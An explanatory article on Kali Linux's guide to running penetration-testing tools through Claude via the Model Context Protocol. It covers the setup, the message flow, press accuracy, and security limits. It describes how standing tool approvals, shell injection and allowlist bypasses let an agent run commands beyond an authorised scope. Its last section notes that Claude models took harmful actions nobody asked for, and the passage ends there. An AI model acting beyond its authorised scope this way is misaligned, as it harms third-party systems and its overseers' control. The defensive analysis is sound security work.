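# Kali Linux's integration with Claude through the Model Context Protocol

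## What did Kali Linux publish in February 2026?

Kali Linux is an operating system for testing the security of computers and networks. On 25 February 2026, its developers published a guide to running its tools through Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The user types a request in ordinary English, Claude chooses a suitable command, and the Kali machine runs it. Claude and the Kali machine communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use outside tools and read outside data. News sites in several countries reported the guide as a new feature of Kali, but it was one only in a loose sense, if at all.

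### Kali Linux and penetration testing

Kali is a Linux distribution, a version of the free Linux operating system with its own selection of programs. It is based on Debian, an older general-purpose distribution, and adds a large collection of security tools. These include Nmap, a port scanner that lists which of a machine's network ports respond, and Metasploit, which supplies ready-made attack code for known flaws. Kali's release history starts on 13 March 2013, and its predecessor, BackTrack Linux, dates from 2006. OffSec, a company that sells security courses and exams, founded Kali and still releases its new versions, according to Help Net Security's *Kali Linux 2025.3 brings improved virtual machine tooling, 10 new tools* (2025).

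New versions come out about every three months. The tools are stored in online "network repositories", and a user installs one by typing its name into an install command. An ordinary Kali installation includes only some of them. The installer with every tool is 13 GB, according to the notes for version 2025.4 (Kali Linux, 2025), while the previous version's standard installer was 4.3 GB. A tool can therefore be part of Kali for months without being on a given tester's machine.

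A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before others do. Testers hired by a company look for ways in, use the ones they find, and report them so the company can close them. In the 2026.1 release notes from Kali Linux (2026), a defender who signs as Tristram describes testing and defending as a feedback loop, in which testers expose gaps and defenders use the findings to fix them.

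Penetration testers use the same techniques as criminal intruders, and many of the same tools, but they have the owner's permission. Most countries treat unauthorised access to a computer as a crime, even if the intruder does no damage. Testers and clients therefore agree on a scope, the list of systems and actions that the owner has authorised. A client's permission to test its web server, for example, does not cover a neighbouring machine at the same hosting company. The same rules apply when a language model writes the commands. Kali's developers avoided the need to arrange permission in their guide by scanning scanme.nmap.org, a machine that the Nmap project keeps online for anyone to practise on.

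### Language models, agents and MCP

A language model is a program that has been trained on a very large body of text and produces text itself. Claude is Anthropic's family of language models, and Kali used Claude Sonnet 4.5. By itself, a model can write a correct Nmap command, but somebody has to run it in a terminal and paste the output back before the model can respond to it.

An agent makes this copying unnecessary. It is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until the task is done. Kali's developers illustrate the loop with a request to scan scanme.nmap.org and, if the scan finds a web server, check for security.txt, a file that tells people how to report security flaws. The model has to read the scan's results before it can choose the next command.

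To act at all, an agent needs a connection to its tools. Developers used to write a separate one for each data source, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), published on 25 November 2024, gives this duplicated work as the reason for a common standard. MCP divides the work between two programs:

- An MCP server offers tools and returns their results. In spite of the name it is often a small program on the user's own machine.
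- An MCP client is the part of an AI application that connects to the server and passes on the model's requests. Each request, or tool call, names a tool and supplies its arguments, for instance a port scan and the address to scan.

Any client can connect to any server that follows the standard, so a server written for one company's model will usually work with another's. Anthropic has since donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation. *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) says that MCP started as a simple way to connect models to tools and that people's projects have become far more ambitious in the two years since. Kali's use of MCP stays close to that original purpose.

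### The guide of 25 February 2026

Kali Linux published a how-to post on its blog, *Kali & LLM* (2026), called "the Kali guide" from here on. It explains how to connect three systems: a Mac running Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, which contains the MCP client; a Kali machine, either on the same network or in a rented data centre; and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which runs on remote servers.

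On the Kali side, a 56 KB package called mcp-kali-server provides the link. Its page in Kali Linux's tool catalogue, *mcp-kali-server*, describes a lightweight bridge that lets an MCP client run commands on a Linux terminal. The code seems to come from outside the Kali team. In Playbooks' directory of MCP servers, *Kali Linux Penetration Testing Tools MCP server* describes a project by the GitHub user Wh0am123 in almost the same words, with the same program file and port number. Kali's developers acknowledge in the guide that they had several other servers to choose from. Another Kali server, listed in the Glama directory, has 72 tools.

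Readers of the guide first set up SSH, the usual encrypted way to log in to a remote machine, then install the package and add a few lines to Claude Desktop's settings file. Next, they ask Claude for a port scan of scanme.nmap.org, a practice machine. Claude Desktop prompts them to approve the server and the command, Nmap runs on the Kali machine, and Claude reports the open ports. Readers also install password crackers and Metasploit, which mcp-kali-server can use, but the guide demonstrates only this one scan.

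Kali's developers give three reasons for using a second computer: some people want a graphical window, the arrangement was "free" (their quotation marks) when they tried it in January 2026, and a Kali machine in a data centre may have a faster connection or be closer to the target. They compare the choice of method to the old arguments over text editors and conclude, "This is a way." They acknowledge that some readers may find it unacceptable, for reasons such as privacy. The guide names Anthropic as the maker of the model but describes no collaboration with the company. The post ends with a note that it was written without AI and a link to OffSec's training in attacking AI systems.

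### The AI tools that came before and after

By February 2026, Kali had been adding AI tools for five months. The table lists the guide alongside Kali releases from around the same time. The last column counts the new tools that Kali's one-line descriptions link to AI.

| Date | Release or post | What it added for AI | AI tools among the new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2025 | Kali 2025.3 | mcp-kali-server, llm-tools-nmap, Gemini CLI | 3 of 10 |
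| 12 December 2025 | Kali 2025.4 | hexstrike-ai | 1 of 3 |
| 25 February 2026 | Blog post | The Kali guide, with Claude Desktop and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – |
| 10 March 2026 | Blog post | A second guide, with models on the tester's own hardware | – |
| 24 March 2026 | Kali 2026.1 | MetasploitMCP | 1 of 8 |
| Last week of June 2026 | Kali 2026.2 | shell-gpt | 1 of 9 |
| October 2026 | Kali 2026.3 | None | 0 of 6 |

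The first and largest batch of tools came with version 2025.3, and it did not favour Anthropic. In the release notes, Kali Linux (2025) listed mcp-kali-server, which connects an AI agent to Kali; llm-tools-nmap, which lets language models scan networks with Nmap; and Gemini CLI, an agent that brings Google's Gemini models into the terminal. The December release added hexstrike-ai, another MCP server. Kali's developers described its purpose more bluntly, writing that it "lets AI agents autonomously run tools".

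MetasploitMCP, an MCP server for Metasploit, followed in March. It is easy to confuse with a later MCP server from Rapid7, the company that maintains Metasploit. Rapid7's server has eight tools for searching attack modules and reading data from earlier scans, but its first version cannot launch anything. Rapid7 had not finished its server when Kali 2026.1 shipped.

Kali's two releases after version 2026.1 give little support to the claim in Positive Technologies' *8 new tools in Kali Linux 2026.1* (2026) that MetasploitMCP confirms a growing trend towards managing tools through agents. Of the nine tools that Kali Linux (2026) announced for version 2026.2, only shell-gpt involves AI, and its description calls it a command-line productivity tool and doesn't mention security testing. The six new tools in version 2026.3, described in Pogorelec's *Kali Linux 2026.3 ships kernel 7.1.5* (2026),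 are conventional and include a port scanner and a program that crawls websites. In total, six of the 36 tools added over five releases are AI tools.

Counting new packages is a crude measure, though, because a bridge that can run any terminal command can already do most of what a more specialised one could. Kali may have had less reason to add others.

Kali Linux also stopped publishing the guides after the second one, on 10 March. Its developers wrote at the time of extending an "LLM-driven Kali series", but in late November 2026 the Kali Linux blog index listed no third guide. The only post after the 2026.3 announcement was about compiling C# programs.

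### The press account

Much of the coverage described something larger than what Kali published. According to HEAL Security's *Kali Linux Integrates Claude AI for Penetration Testing via Model Context Protocol*, Kali had "officially introduced a native AI-assisted penetration testing workflow". HackersOnlineClub's *The Future of Pentesting* described Claude's integration "directly with the operating system" as a "groundbreaking move". The regional newspaper The Goan reported that Kali had formally introduced support for natural-language control, and Pplware's Portuguese-language *Nova era dos testes de penetração* said that Kali now integrates artificial intelligence.

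"Official" is fair. Kali's own team wrote the guide, put it on Kali's own site and distributes the package through Kali's own repositories.

The integration is not "native" if that word means built in. Claude Desktop runs on the Mac and had no official Linux version in January 2026, and the model runs in the cloud. Only mcp-kali-server and the security tools run on Kali, and the user has to install mcp-kali-server first. The guide's trial began on a minimal Kali system that lacked even Nmap. The operating system itself did not change on 25 February. When the next version came out a month later, Kali's developers listed a new visual theme, a BackTrack mode for the desktop, a birthday event and eight new tools as its highlights, and mentioned the two AI guides further down, in a list of recent blog posts.

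The reports also linked the setup to Claude more closely than Kali did. The package page names two clients, Claude Desktop and another chat application called 5ire. The March guide explains how to connect the same package to small models from other developers, running on the tester's own computer. Pplware's article had ended with a joke that the tool would be worth having if only it worked offline, which is the setup the March guide covers.

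In the PCQuest magazine article *Kali Linux just made penetration testing conversational with Claude AI*, Sharma called the February post an "update" and supplied his own setup instructions, which differ from Kali's in one important line. The package contains two programs with similar names, `mcp-server` and `kali-server-mcp`. Kali's developers have Claude Desktop start `mcp-server`, which then contacts `kali-server-mcp`, already running on the Kali machine. Sharma's settings start `kali-server-mcp` instead, which is the wrong program. He is more careful about the risks. He warns of manipulated prompts and overly broad tool permissions, and tells firms to confirm that their client agreements allow test data to go to a cloud service.

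Other reports were more accurate. SQ Magazine wrote that the Kali team had "rolled out" a workflow, but it specified Claude Desktop on macOS and reproduced Kali's announcement on X, in which the team promised only a post about an alternative method of using Kali. Positive Technologies correctly dated mcp-kali-server to the September release.

The guide Kali Linux published in February 2026 gave testers fuller documentation for mcp-kali-server. Until then, the package page had offered only a short description, an install command and the options of the two programs. The guide set out steps that Kali's team had tried, starting from a clean system, and included the log lines to expect and the warning that appears when tools are missing. It also drew attention to the package, which in September 2025 had been just one of the "10 new tools" in Help Net Security's headline, listed after the improvements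 to virtual machines.

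## How does a request typed to Claude become a command on Kali?

In the Kali guide's setup, a request typed to Claude goes through six steps:

1. The user types a request in Claude Desktop, which sends it to the model on Anthropic's servers along with a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a port scan of a certain address.
3. Once the user has approved the call, Claude Desktop sends it over an SSH connection to `mcp-server`, the MCP server on the Kali machine.
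4. `mcp-server` passes the call to `kali-server-mcp`, a small web service on the same machine.
5. `kali-server-mcp` puts together a command, runs it and collects the output.
6. The output goes back the same way to the model, which either answers the user or makes another tool call.

### Connecting Claude Desktop to Kali

Claude Desktop reads its list of MCP servers from a settings file, `claude_desktop_config.json`, when it starts. Users therefore have to restart it after editing the file. The entry in Kali Linux's guide amounts to this:

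```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "mcp-kali-server": {
      "command": "ssh",
      "args": ["kali@192.168.1.30", "mcp-server"],
      "transport": "stdio"
    }
  }
}
```

The name `mcp-kali-server` is only a label for the connection. `command` and `args` together form the line `ssh kali@192.168.1.30 mcp-server`, which logs in to the Kali machine at that address and starts `mcp-server` there. The last setting, `stdio`, stands for standard input and output, the text streams a program normally uses to receive and return data.

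The user first has to create an SSH key, a file that takes the place of a password, and copy its public half to Kali, because Claude Desktop runs `ssh` in the background, where nobody could type a password.

Under the version of the standard that applied in February 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a client using `stdio` launches the server as a subprocess, writes messages to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security survey of MCP servers, describes this method as confining the server to the local machine. The setup in the Kali guide avoids that limit by running `ssh` as the subprocess on the Mac. `ssh` passes everything it receives to `mcp-server` on Kali and sends back the replies, encrypting the traffic in both directions.

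Each message takes up one line, and the standard forbids a server to write anything else to standard output, where it would mix with the messages. Log lines can go to standard error, a separate stream, but the code in Glama's *mcp_server.py* sends them to standard output. Glama's copy comes from a fork, a separately maintained version of the project, so it may differ from Kali's package, although its start-up messages match those printed in the Kali guide. The connection worked in the guide's trial, so either Kali's package logs somewhere else or Claude Desktop skips lines it cannot read.

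### The handshake and the list of tools

Claude Desktop first sends an `initialize` message containing the protocol version it uses and the features it supports. `mcp-server` replies with its own version and features. Claude Desktop then sends `tools/list`, and `mcp-server` returns a list of its tools. As Padilla explains, each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, so their wording can affect which command runs.

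Glama's copy of `mcp-server` offers 12 tools. Ten of them each run one security program:

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| Nmap | Finds open ports and identifies the software behind them |
| Dirb | Looks for hidden pages on a website by trying names from a list |
| Gobuster | Does the same for pages, and also looks for subdomains |
| Nikto | Checks a web server for outdated software and bad settings |
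| WPScan | Checks sites that run WordPress, a publishing system, for known flaws |
| enum4linux | Lists users, groups and shared folders on Windows and Samba machines |
| sqlmap | Tests web pages for SQL injection, a flaw that exposes the database behind a site |
| Hydra | Tries passwords against a live login service |
| John the Ripper | Recovers passwords from hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store them |
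| Metasploit | Runs ready-made modules for scanning and attack |

Of the other two, `server_health` checks whether four of these programs are present, and `execute_command` runs any command that a user could type in a terminal. The model can use the rest of Kali's collection through `execute_command`, so the ten wrapped programs are mainly a convenience. Their descriptions give the model the right argument names, some sensible defaults and examples of common options.

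The July 2026 version of the protocol has since removed the `initialize` handshake, and every request now carries the version and client details itself (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This should not break Kali's setup, because all the main development kits for MCP remain compatible with older versions, according to GitHub (2026). A mirror of Kali's repositories run by NLUUG, a Dutch open-systems association, has version 1.26.0 of the Python library that `mcp-server` depends on, which was built in early February 2026 and so written for the older handshake. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support for the new version was coming to all Claude products.

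### A tool call and its reply

The Kali guide shows the commands that ran on Kali but not the MCP messages that led to them. From the tool definition in Glama's copy and the message format of the time, the call for a port scan would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "nmap_scan",
    "arguments": {"target": "scanme.nmap.org"}
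  }
}
```

- `jsonrpc` gives the version of JSON-RPC, a general format for requests between programs, on which MCP builds.
- `id` is a number that the client chooses. The reply has the same number, so the client can match the two.
- `method` is the kind of request, here a tool call.
- `name` is the tool, and `arguments` holds the values for it. `nmap_scan` also accepts a scan type, a range of ports and additional Nmap options, but only the target is compulsory.

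The reply, with Nmap's report cut short, would be:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "{\"stdout\": \"PORT STATE SERVICE ...\", \"stderr\": \"\", \"return_code\": 0, \"success\": true, \"timed_out\": false}"
    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

- `content` is a list of the items that the tool returned. This one is text, but Model Context Protocol (2025) also allows images and audio.
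- `stdout` holds everything that Nmap printed, and `stderr` holds its error messages.
- `return_code` is the number with which a program ends. By convention, 0 means that it finished normally.
- `success` and `timed_out` come from the web service, and show whether the command worked and whether it ran out of time.
- `isError` shows whether the tool call itself failed.

A command can fail without setting `isError` to true. When the web service is unreachable, for example, Glama's copy of `mcp-server` catches the error and returns an ordinary result with `success` set to false. The model can detect the failure only from the result's text.

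### The port scan in the guide

For their trial, Kali's developers asked Claude for a port scan of scanme.nmap.org. After they approved the tool call, `mcp-server` turned it into an HTTP request, the kind web browsers send, and passed it to `kali-server-mcp`, which they had already started in a separate terminal. This program uses Flask, a Python toolkit for small web services, and listens on port 5000 at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. The HTTP request therefore stayed inside the Kali machine.

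The code in Glama's *kali_server.py* shows what happens next. The web service writes `nmap`, adds the scan type and any other options, puts the target at the end and gives the resulting line to the shell, the program that interprets commands typed in a terminal. The log in the Kali guide records the result:

| Time on 21 January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:20:21.688 | The web service starts checking for Nmap, Gobuster, Dirb and Nikto |
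| 14:21:25.385 | `nmap -sV scanme.nmap.org` starts |
| 14:21:39.295 | The web service returns the output |

The scan took about 13.9 seconds, almost all of it Nmap's own running time, so a tester who typed the command by hand would have waited about as long. The log does not include the time the model took to choose the tool and write up the results.

The check at 14:20:21 is probably the one that `mcp-server` makes whenever it starts, since the scan came more than a minute later. The check covers only four of the ten wrapped programs, so if Hydra or Metasploit is missing, the user finds out when a call to it fails.

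The developers had asked only for a port scan, but `-sV` also makes Nmap send test messages to each open port to identify the software and version running there. The model may have chosen this option, or `mcp-server` may have added it. In Glama's copy, `-sV` is the default scan type, which the server fills in whenever the model leaves that argument out. The call shown above, which gives only a target, would have produced exactly the logged command. Whoever wrote the defaults may therefore have determined part of how the English request became a command. The added version scan matters little on a practice machine, but on a client's network it sends more traffic than a plain port scan and is easier to notice.

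The model wrote its answer after the output came back. The guide's longer example also includes a request for a site's security.txt file. None of the ten wrapped programs is meant for fetching a single page, so the model would probably make another call, using `execute_command` to run a download program such as curl. Each call starts a new shell on Kali, so changing folders in one call does not affect the next. Only the files on the disk and the conversation carry over from one call to the next. The conversation, including all tool output, goes to Anthropic's servers.

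### Which program is which?

The package's naming is confusing. Kali Linux's help text calls `mcp-server` the "Kali MCP Client", although it is the server in MCP terms. It is a client only in the sense that it connects to the web service. `kali-server-mcp` does not use MCP, despite its name.

The original project has since renamed both files, while Kali's commands seem to have stayed the same:

| What the program does | Command in Kali | Older file name | Newer file name |
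|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges MCP messages with Claude Desktop | `mcp-server` | `mcp_server.py` | `client.py` |
| Receives HTTP requests and runs commands | `kali-server-mcp` | `kali_server.py` | `server.py` |

A third-party summary of Kali Linux's tool page from April 2026 still lists the commands `mcp-server` and `kali-server-mcp`. The README, or introductory page, of the Kali Linux MCP server project uses the new file names but incorrectly gives `kali-server-mcp --server` and an address as the command for package users to start the client. According to Kali's help text, only `mcp-server` has a `--server` option.

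Sharma's settings, which start `kali-server-mcp` over SSH, cannot work with the package as Kali documents it. That program waits for HTTP requests on port 5000 and does not read MCP messages from its standard input, so Claude Desktop would send `initialize` and never get a valid reply. Changing the last argument to `mcp-server` and starting `kali-server-mcp` separately fixes the problem. The renaming does not make Sharma's settings work, because the project still keeps the two programs separate.

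The README also describes running `client.py` on the tester's own computer and `server.py` on Kali. The MCP messages then stay on the tester's computer, and the HTTP requests cross the network instead. The README recommends sending these requests through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted channel between the two machines, and strongly discourages exposing the web service directly to the network. The Kali guide's setup needs no tunnel for these requests because both programs run on Kali.

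### What happens to long scans?

`mcp-server` waits up to 300 seconds for the web service to answer, unless the user sets another limit. The scan in the guide took less than 15 seconds, but scanning all 65,535 ports on a machine, searching for weak passwords, or scanning a whole office network can take much longer than five minutes.

The web service may have a shorter limit of its own. In Glama's copy it is 180 seconds, although the comment beside the number reads "5 minutes". When the time is up, the web service stops the command, returns any output so far and sets `timed_out` to true. It also sets `success` to true if there was any output. A model that relied only on `success` would treat an unfinished scan as complete and might report that a machine has no other open ports.

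Partial output may also be of little use. Nmap normally prints a machine's table of ports only after it has finished scanning that machine, so a scan of one machine that stops after three minutes may return little more than a heading.

Kali's documentation does not mention the 180-second limit. If Kali's package has it too, raising the five-minute timeout in `mcp-server` will not help with long scans, because the web service will still stop them after three minutes. If the package lacks it, `mcp-server` times out after five minutes and returns an error without any output, but the command may keep running on Kali. The model could then start the same scan again while the first is still running.

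Testers can avoid both problems by asking for scans of a few thousand ports at a time. They can also have the model run a long scan in the background, save the output to a file, and read the file in a later call.

MCP has an optional extension for long jobs, called Tasks. The server returns a reference to the job instead of a result, and the client uses that reference to check progress or cancel the job. Tasks was experimental in the November 2025 version and became an official extension in July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol. Glama's copy of `mcp-server` does not use Tasks, and each of its calls waits for the command to end.

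### Plain text and structured output

The model receives Nmap's report as the same plain text a person would see in a terminal. The reply has separate fields for errors and the return code, but the ports, services and version numbers are all in one block of text. Language models can usually read this text easily, but ordinary software cannot parse it reliably, which makes it harder to save the results in a database, compare two scans or check the model's summary automatically.

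MCP has let tools return structured data since its June 2025 version. A tool can put a JSON object in a field called `structuredContent` and publish a schema that defines the object's format for other programs (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It should also include the same data as text for older clients. The field only helps if somebody has written code to parse the security program's report, because putting `stdout` straight into it would leave the ports in unstructured text.

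The Kali server with 72 tools takes the structured approach. Its developer, puffert, presents it in *Kali MCP Server* as a replacement for mcp-kali-server. Its Nmap tool reads scan results from XML, a format meant for software, and returns a list of machines, each with its ports and services as separate entries. The server also stores the machines, passwords and flaws it has found, so a later call can look them up without repeating a scan. Long scans can run as background jobs, which the model checks from time to time. The server limits output to 200 KB per call because a very long report could fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

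puffert's comparison with mcp-kali-server is partly unfair. It describes the older server's 12 tools as taking a whole command in a single piece of text, but in Glama's copy only `execute_command` works that way. It also contrasts HTTP with its own connection over SSH. In the Kali guide, Claude Desktop connects over SSH too, and HTTP links only the two programs on Kali. The stronger points in its favour are the stored results, the background jobs and the structured reports.

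Structured output also has drawbacks. puffert had to write 14 parsers, pieces of code that each extract data from one kind of report. A parser can miss a result when a new version of a program changes its wording, and it drops any detail it was not written to extract. Such a detail may be an unusual warning that a tester needs to see, and the plain text would have kept it. puffert tests the parsers on sample reports but gives no measurements of whether Claude makes fewer mistakes with their output than with the original text.

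## What can Claude do on the Kali machine, and what limits it?

`execute_command` accepts any terminal command, so besides running security programs on the Kali machine, Claude can read and delete files, download more software and connect to other machines. In the Kali guide's setup, the user has to approve tool calls, commands run with the rights of an ordinary account, and the web service accepts connections only from the Kali machine itself. A user can loosen all three limits. mcp-kali-server does not seem to check whether each target is within the authorised scope of a penetration test.

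### The approval prompt

If the tester refuses a tool call at the approval prompt, the call never leaves the Mac. The prompt is also the only limit that uses the tester's own knowledge. A tester who knows the client can see that an address belongs to a different company, or that a round of password guessing would lock staff out of their accounts.

MCP recommends approval prompts but does not require them. Model Context Protocol's tutorial on connecting Claude Desktop to a user's files says that every action needs explicit approval. However, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, says only that applications "should" ask for confirmation and "should" show the user a tool's inputs before calling it. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason.

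The specification sets stricter rules for servers, which must validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their output. Glama's copy of the web service does very little of this. It checks that required arguments are not empty and that Gobuster's mode is one of four. The programmer left a comment that "more sophisticated validation would be better" beside the line that adds extra options to an Nmap command.

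*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined four MCP applications, including Claude Desktop. By default, these applications ask the user to approve every tool call, but they also have an "auto-run" mode that skips this step. Auto-run can cover every tool on every connected server or only the tools and servers the user has picked.

Even the narrow form of permission covers a tool whatever its arguments are. If a tester permanently allows `nmap_scan` after trying it on a practice machine, later scans of any other address run without a prompt. Permanently allowing `execute_command` lets Claude run any command without a prompt.

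Li and Gao compared the models' replies with the calls that the applications then made, and found that the applications did not verify the replies independently. The applications would call a tool that no longer existed if the model reused its name from earlier in the conversation. Li and Gao repeated each experiment five times for every pairing of application and model, which is enough to show that the problem occurs but not how often it does.

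Testers have a reason to turn on auto-run, since a full penetration test can take hundreds of commands. Others may keep the approval prompt but stop reading it. Nobody seems to have measured how often Claude Desktop users approve tool calls by habit.

A single approval can also cover several decisions. When run by hand, sqlmap pauses for the user to answer questions, but Glama's copy starts it with an option that accepts the default answers. The Metasploit tool selects an attack module, sets its options and launches it in one call. The tester has to judge the whole action from the arguments on the screen, which some applications can hide in a collapsed view.

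### The rights of the account

`kali-server-mcp` runs every command under the account that started it. In the guide, Kali Linux's developers start it without `sudo`, so commands run as `kali`, an ordinary account, rather than as root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. Claude's commands can't normally change system files or read other users' private files, but they can read and delete any file that belongs to `kali`. On a working tester's machine, those files may include SSH keys, recovered passwords and reports for other clients.

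The `kali` account is allowed to use `sudo`, and the developers install packages that way. If `sudo` requires a password, a command Claude sends through the web service will normally fail, because nobody is at a terminal to enter the password. On some machines, especially rented ones, the default account can use `sudo` without a password, so using an ordinary account there gives little more protection than using root.

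Running the service in the background carries a similar risk. The guide suggests systemd, which manages background services on Linux, but gives no details. A system-wide systemd service runs as root unless its settings name another account, so a tester who writes the shortest working configuration gives Claude full control of the machine.

Limiting the account's rights mostly protects the Kali machine and does little to protect other systems. An ordinary account can still connect to any address the machine can reach, and it needs no special rights to guess passwords on the wrong company's login page.

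### The network address

The approval prompt covers only requests that come through Claude Desktop. In Glama's copy, the web service requires no password or token and runs whatever it receives, so its main protection is the address it listens on. The guide uses 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the Kali machine can reach. The README of the Kali Linux MCP server project lists that address as the default and describes the alternative, 0.0.0.0, as "very dangerous". That setting opens the service to every network the machine is on, so anyone who can reach port 5000 can run commands on the machine without Claude or an approval prompt.

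Older versions may have accepted commands from the whole network by default. Glama's copy always listens on 0.0.0.0. Kali Linux's package page from September 2025 lists the same two options for the web service as that copy, a port number and a debug mode, with no setting for the address. By January 2026, the log in the guide showed 127.0.0.1. A machine set up in autumn 2025 and never updated may therefore still be open to its whole network. The options alone don't prove this, but a tester can check the address the service prints when it starts.

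Listening on 127.0.0.1 does not remove all the risk. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55786* (2026) describes a flaw in flyto-core, another MCP server that runs shell commands without requiring a login. (A CVE is a numbered public record of a software flaw.) GitLab rates the flaw 8.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, even though flyto-core listens on 127.0.0.1 by default. If a user opens the server to a network, attackers elsewhere can exploit it too. mcp-kali-server also listens on 127.0.0.1 by default and requires no login, so another user of the Kali machine, or a malicious program on it, could run commands as `kali`.

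An access token would help in both cases. magichrist's *Kali MCP Server*, a separate project, supports one and tells users to always set it before opening the server to a network.

Open MCP servers are fairly common. In August 2026, Padilla published a study of MCP servers on the public internet, using addresses from 11 sources, including GitHub, certificate records and internet-wide scans. In four rounds between 15 and 24 July, Padilla sent the opening MCP handshake to up to 4,110 addresses per round to confirm which were live servers. Padilla then ran automated tests for flaws on those that responded properly and checked the serious findings by hand.

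| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 640 | Servers confirmed over the four rounds |
| 414 | Servers that went through the full tests |
| 380 of 414 | Servers without OAuth, a standard login system |
| 106 of 464 | Servers with tools that need no login at all, in the round of 21 July |
| 41 of 464 | Servers that Padilla rated critical, in the same round |
| 687 | Tools, across the 640 servers, that run shell commands without a login |
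| 68 | Flaws reported to the servers' developers |

In the study, 92% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but this overstates how many are open, because a server without OAuth may still require a key or a token. In the one round where Padilla counted them, 23% of servers had tools that needed no login of any kind. The 687 shell tools belong to far fewer than 687 servers. About 9% of the servers in the same round were critical, which Padilla describes as running shell commands without a login. Three days later, 22% of the critical servers had gone offline, compared with 42% of all servers. Padilla worked alone, and nobody else has yet repeated the measurements.

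None of these figures covers the Kali guide's setup. Padilla excluded servers that communicate through standard input and output, such as `mcp-server`. `kali-server-mcp` does not use MCP, so an exposed copy would have failed the handshake and been left out of the count.

### Checking targets against the scope

In Glama's copy, the tools that take a target check only that the user or the model has supplied one. The README doesn't mention a list of authorised targets either. Its disclaimer prohibits unauthorised access, but no code enforces this. With mcp-kali-server, the scope of a test exists only in the tester's agreement with the client and in what the tester has typed to Claude.

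Other Kali servers do have such checks. Glama's *kali-ssh-mcp* describes a server with "a hard scope allowlist" and a full audit log. *Kali Linux MCP Server*, by pellax, offers a setting for the networks the tools may target, but it is optional and has no default value.

A list of targets is easiest to enforce when a server offers a few tools, each with one clearly marked target. kali-ssh-mcp, for example, names four scanning programs. With a tool like `execute_command`, the target can be anywhere in the command, or inside a script that the command starts. Even when the target is clearly marked, a website in scope may redirect a program to another company's site, and a domain name may point to a new address by the time the scan begins. Clients often restrict actions as well, such as by forbidding password guessing during working hours, and a list of addresses cannot include those rules.

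### Why is it hard to filter commands?

A server could try to recognise dangerous commands and refuse to run them. This is difficult because one line of text can contain several commands in a row, or one command nested inside another, and the shell will run them all.

mcp-kubernetes-server shows how a filter can miss this. The server lets a model manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, and has options to forbid commands that write or delete. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025), its filter looked only at the first word. A line that started with a harmless request for the version number and continued with a deletion passed as harmless. GitLab gives the flaw a low score of 3.7 and lists no fixed version. Its suggested remedies are to turn off the affected commands altogether, or to put the server behind a proxy that lets through only listed subcommands.

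A second flaw in the same server, a command injection vulnerability, made its read-only mode ineffective. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59377* (2025), the server put the caller's arguments into a shell command, so the shell also ran any commands hidden in them.

Lists of allowed commands have also failed. VulnCheck's *cli-mcp-server 0.2.5 Command Allowlist Bypass via Shell Substitution* describes a check that missed forbidden commands nested inside allowed ones when the user had enabled certain shell features. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) traces another flaw to a server's handling of its list of allowed commands. The initiative published this advisory in April 2026, more than seven months after telling the vendor about the flaw. Servers that offer only one program can also be vulnerable. GitLab's *CVE-2026-3484*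 (2026) records command injection in an MCP server built to run Nmap.

The most serious case for Kali users is HexStrike AI, the server that Kali packages as hexstrike-ai. NVD's *CVE-2025-35028 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, explains that a caller can attach an extra command to an argument and that the server does not try to remove it. The command runs with the server's rights, typically root. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35028* (2025), published by the Austin hacker group that found the flaw, estimates its severity score at 9.1, assuming the default setup with no login. AHA! told the developer on 1 October 2025 and published the flaw on 30 November, 12 days before Kali announced hexstrike-ai as a new tool. AHA! lists no fix, and it is unclear whether Kali's package contained the flaw.

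Nobody seems to have published a CVE for mcp-kali-server itself, but this is weak evidence that the server is safe. Glama's copy joins a command's arguments into one line for the shell, as HexStrike AI does. Because the server is meant to run any command, an attacker who can already reach `execute_command` gains nothing from injection, so researchers may see no flaw to report.

The weakness does matter for standing permissions. A tester who permanently allows `nmap_scan` but keeps the prompt for `execute_command` has allowed any command, not only scans, because the server passes the extra options of `nmap_scan` to the shell unchecked. The server's developer could fix this by starting Nmap directly, without a shell. Even then, many security programs can write files or run scripts, so the permission would still cover more than its name suggests.

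### Rapid7's read-only server

The Metasploit server that Rapid7 released in May 2026 avoids the problem because its eight tools can only look up information. None of them can launch an attack, however a user or an attacker words the request, so the tester has to launch any attack by hand.

This restriction may not last, because Rapid7 plans to add tools for running modules, working in sessions on compromised machines and changing the database. It also applies only to Rapid7's server. If a tester also connects Claude Desktop to mcp-kali-server, Claude can look up a module through Rapid7's server and launch it through mcp-kali-server.

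### What have Claude models done under looser limits?

A command can go beyond the scope because of a flaw, a careless approval, or the model's own behaviour. In October 2026, two organisations described cases in which Claude models took harmful or unintended actions that nobody had asked for.

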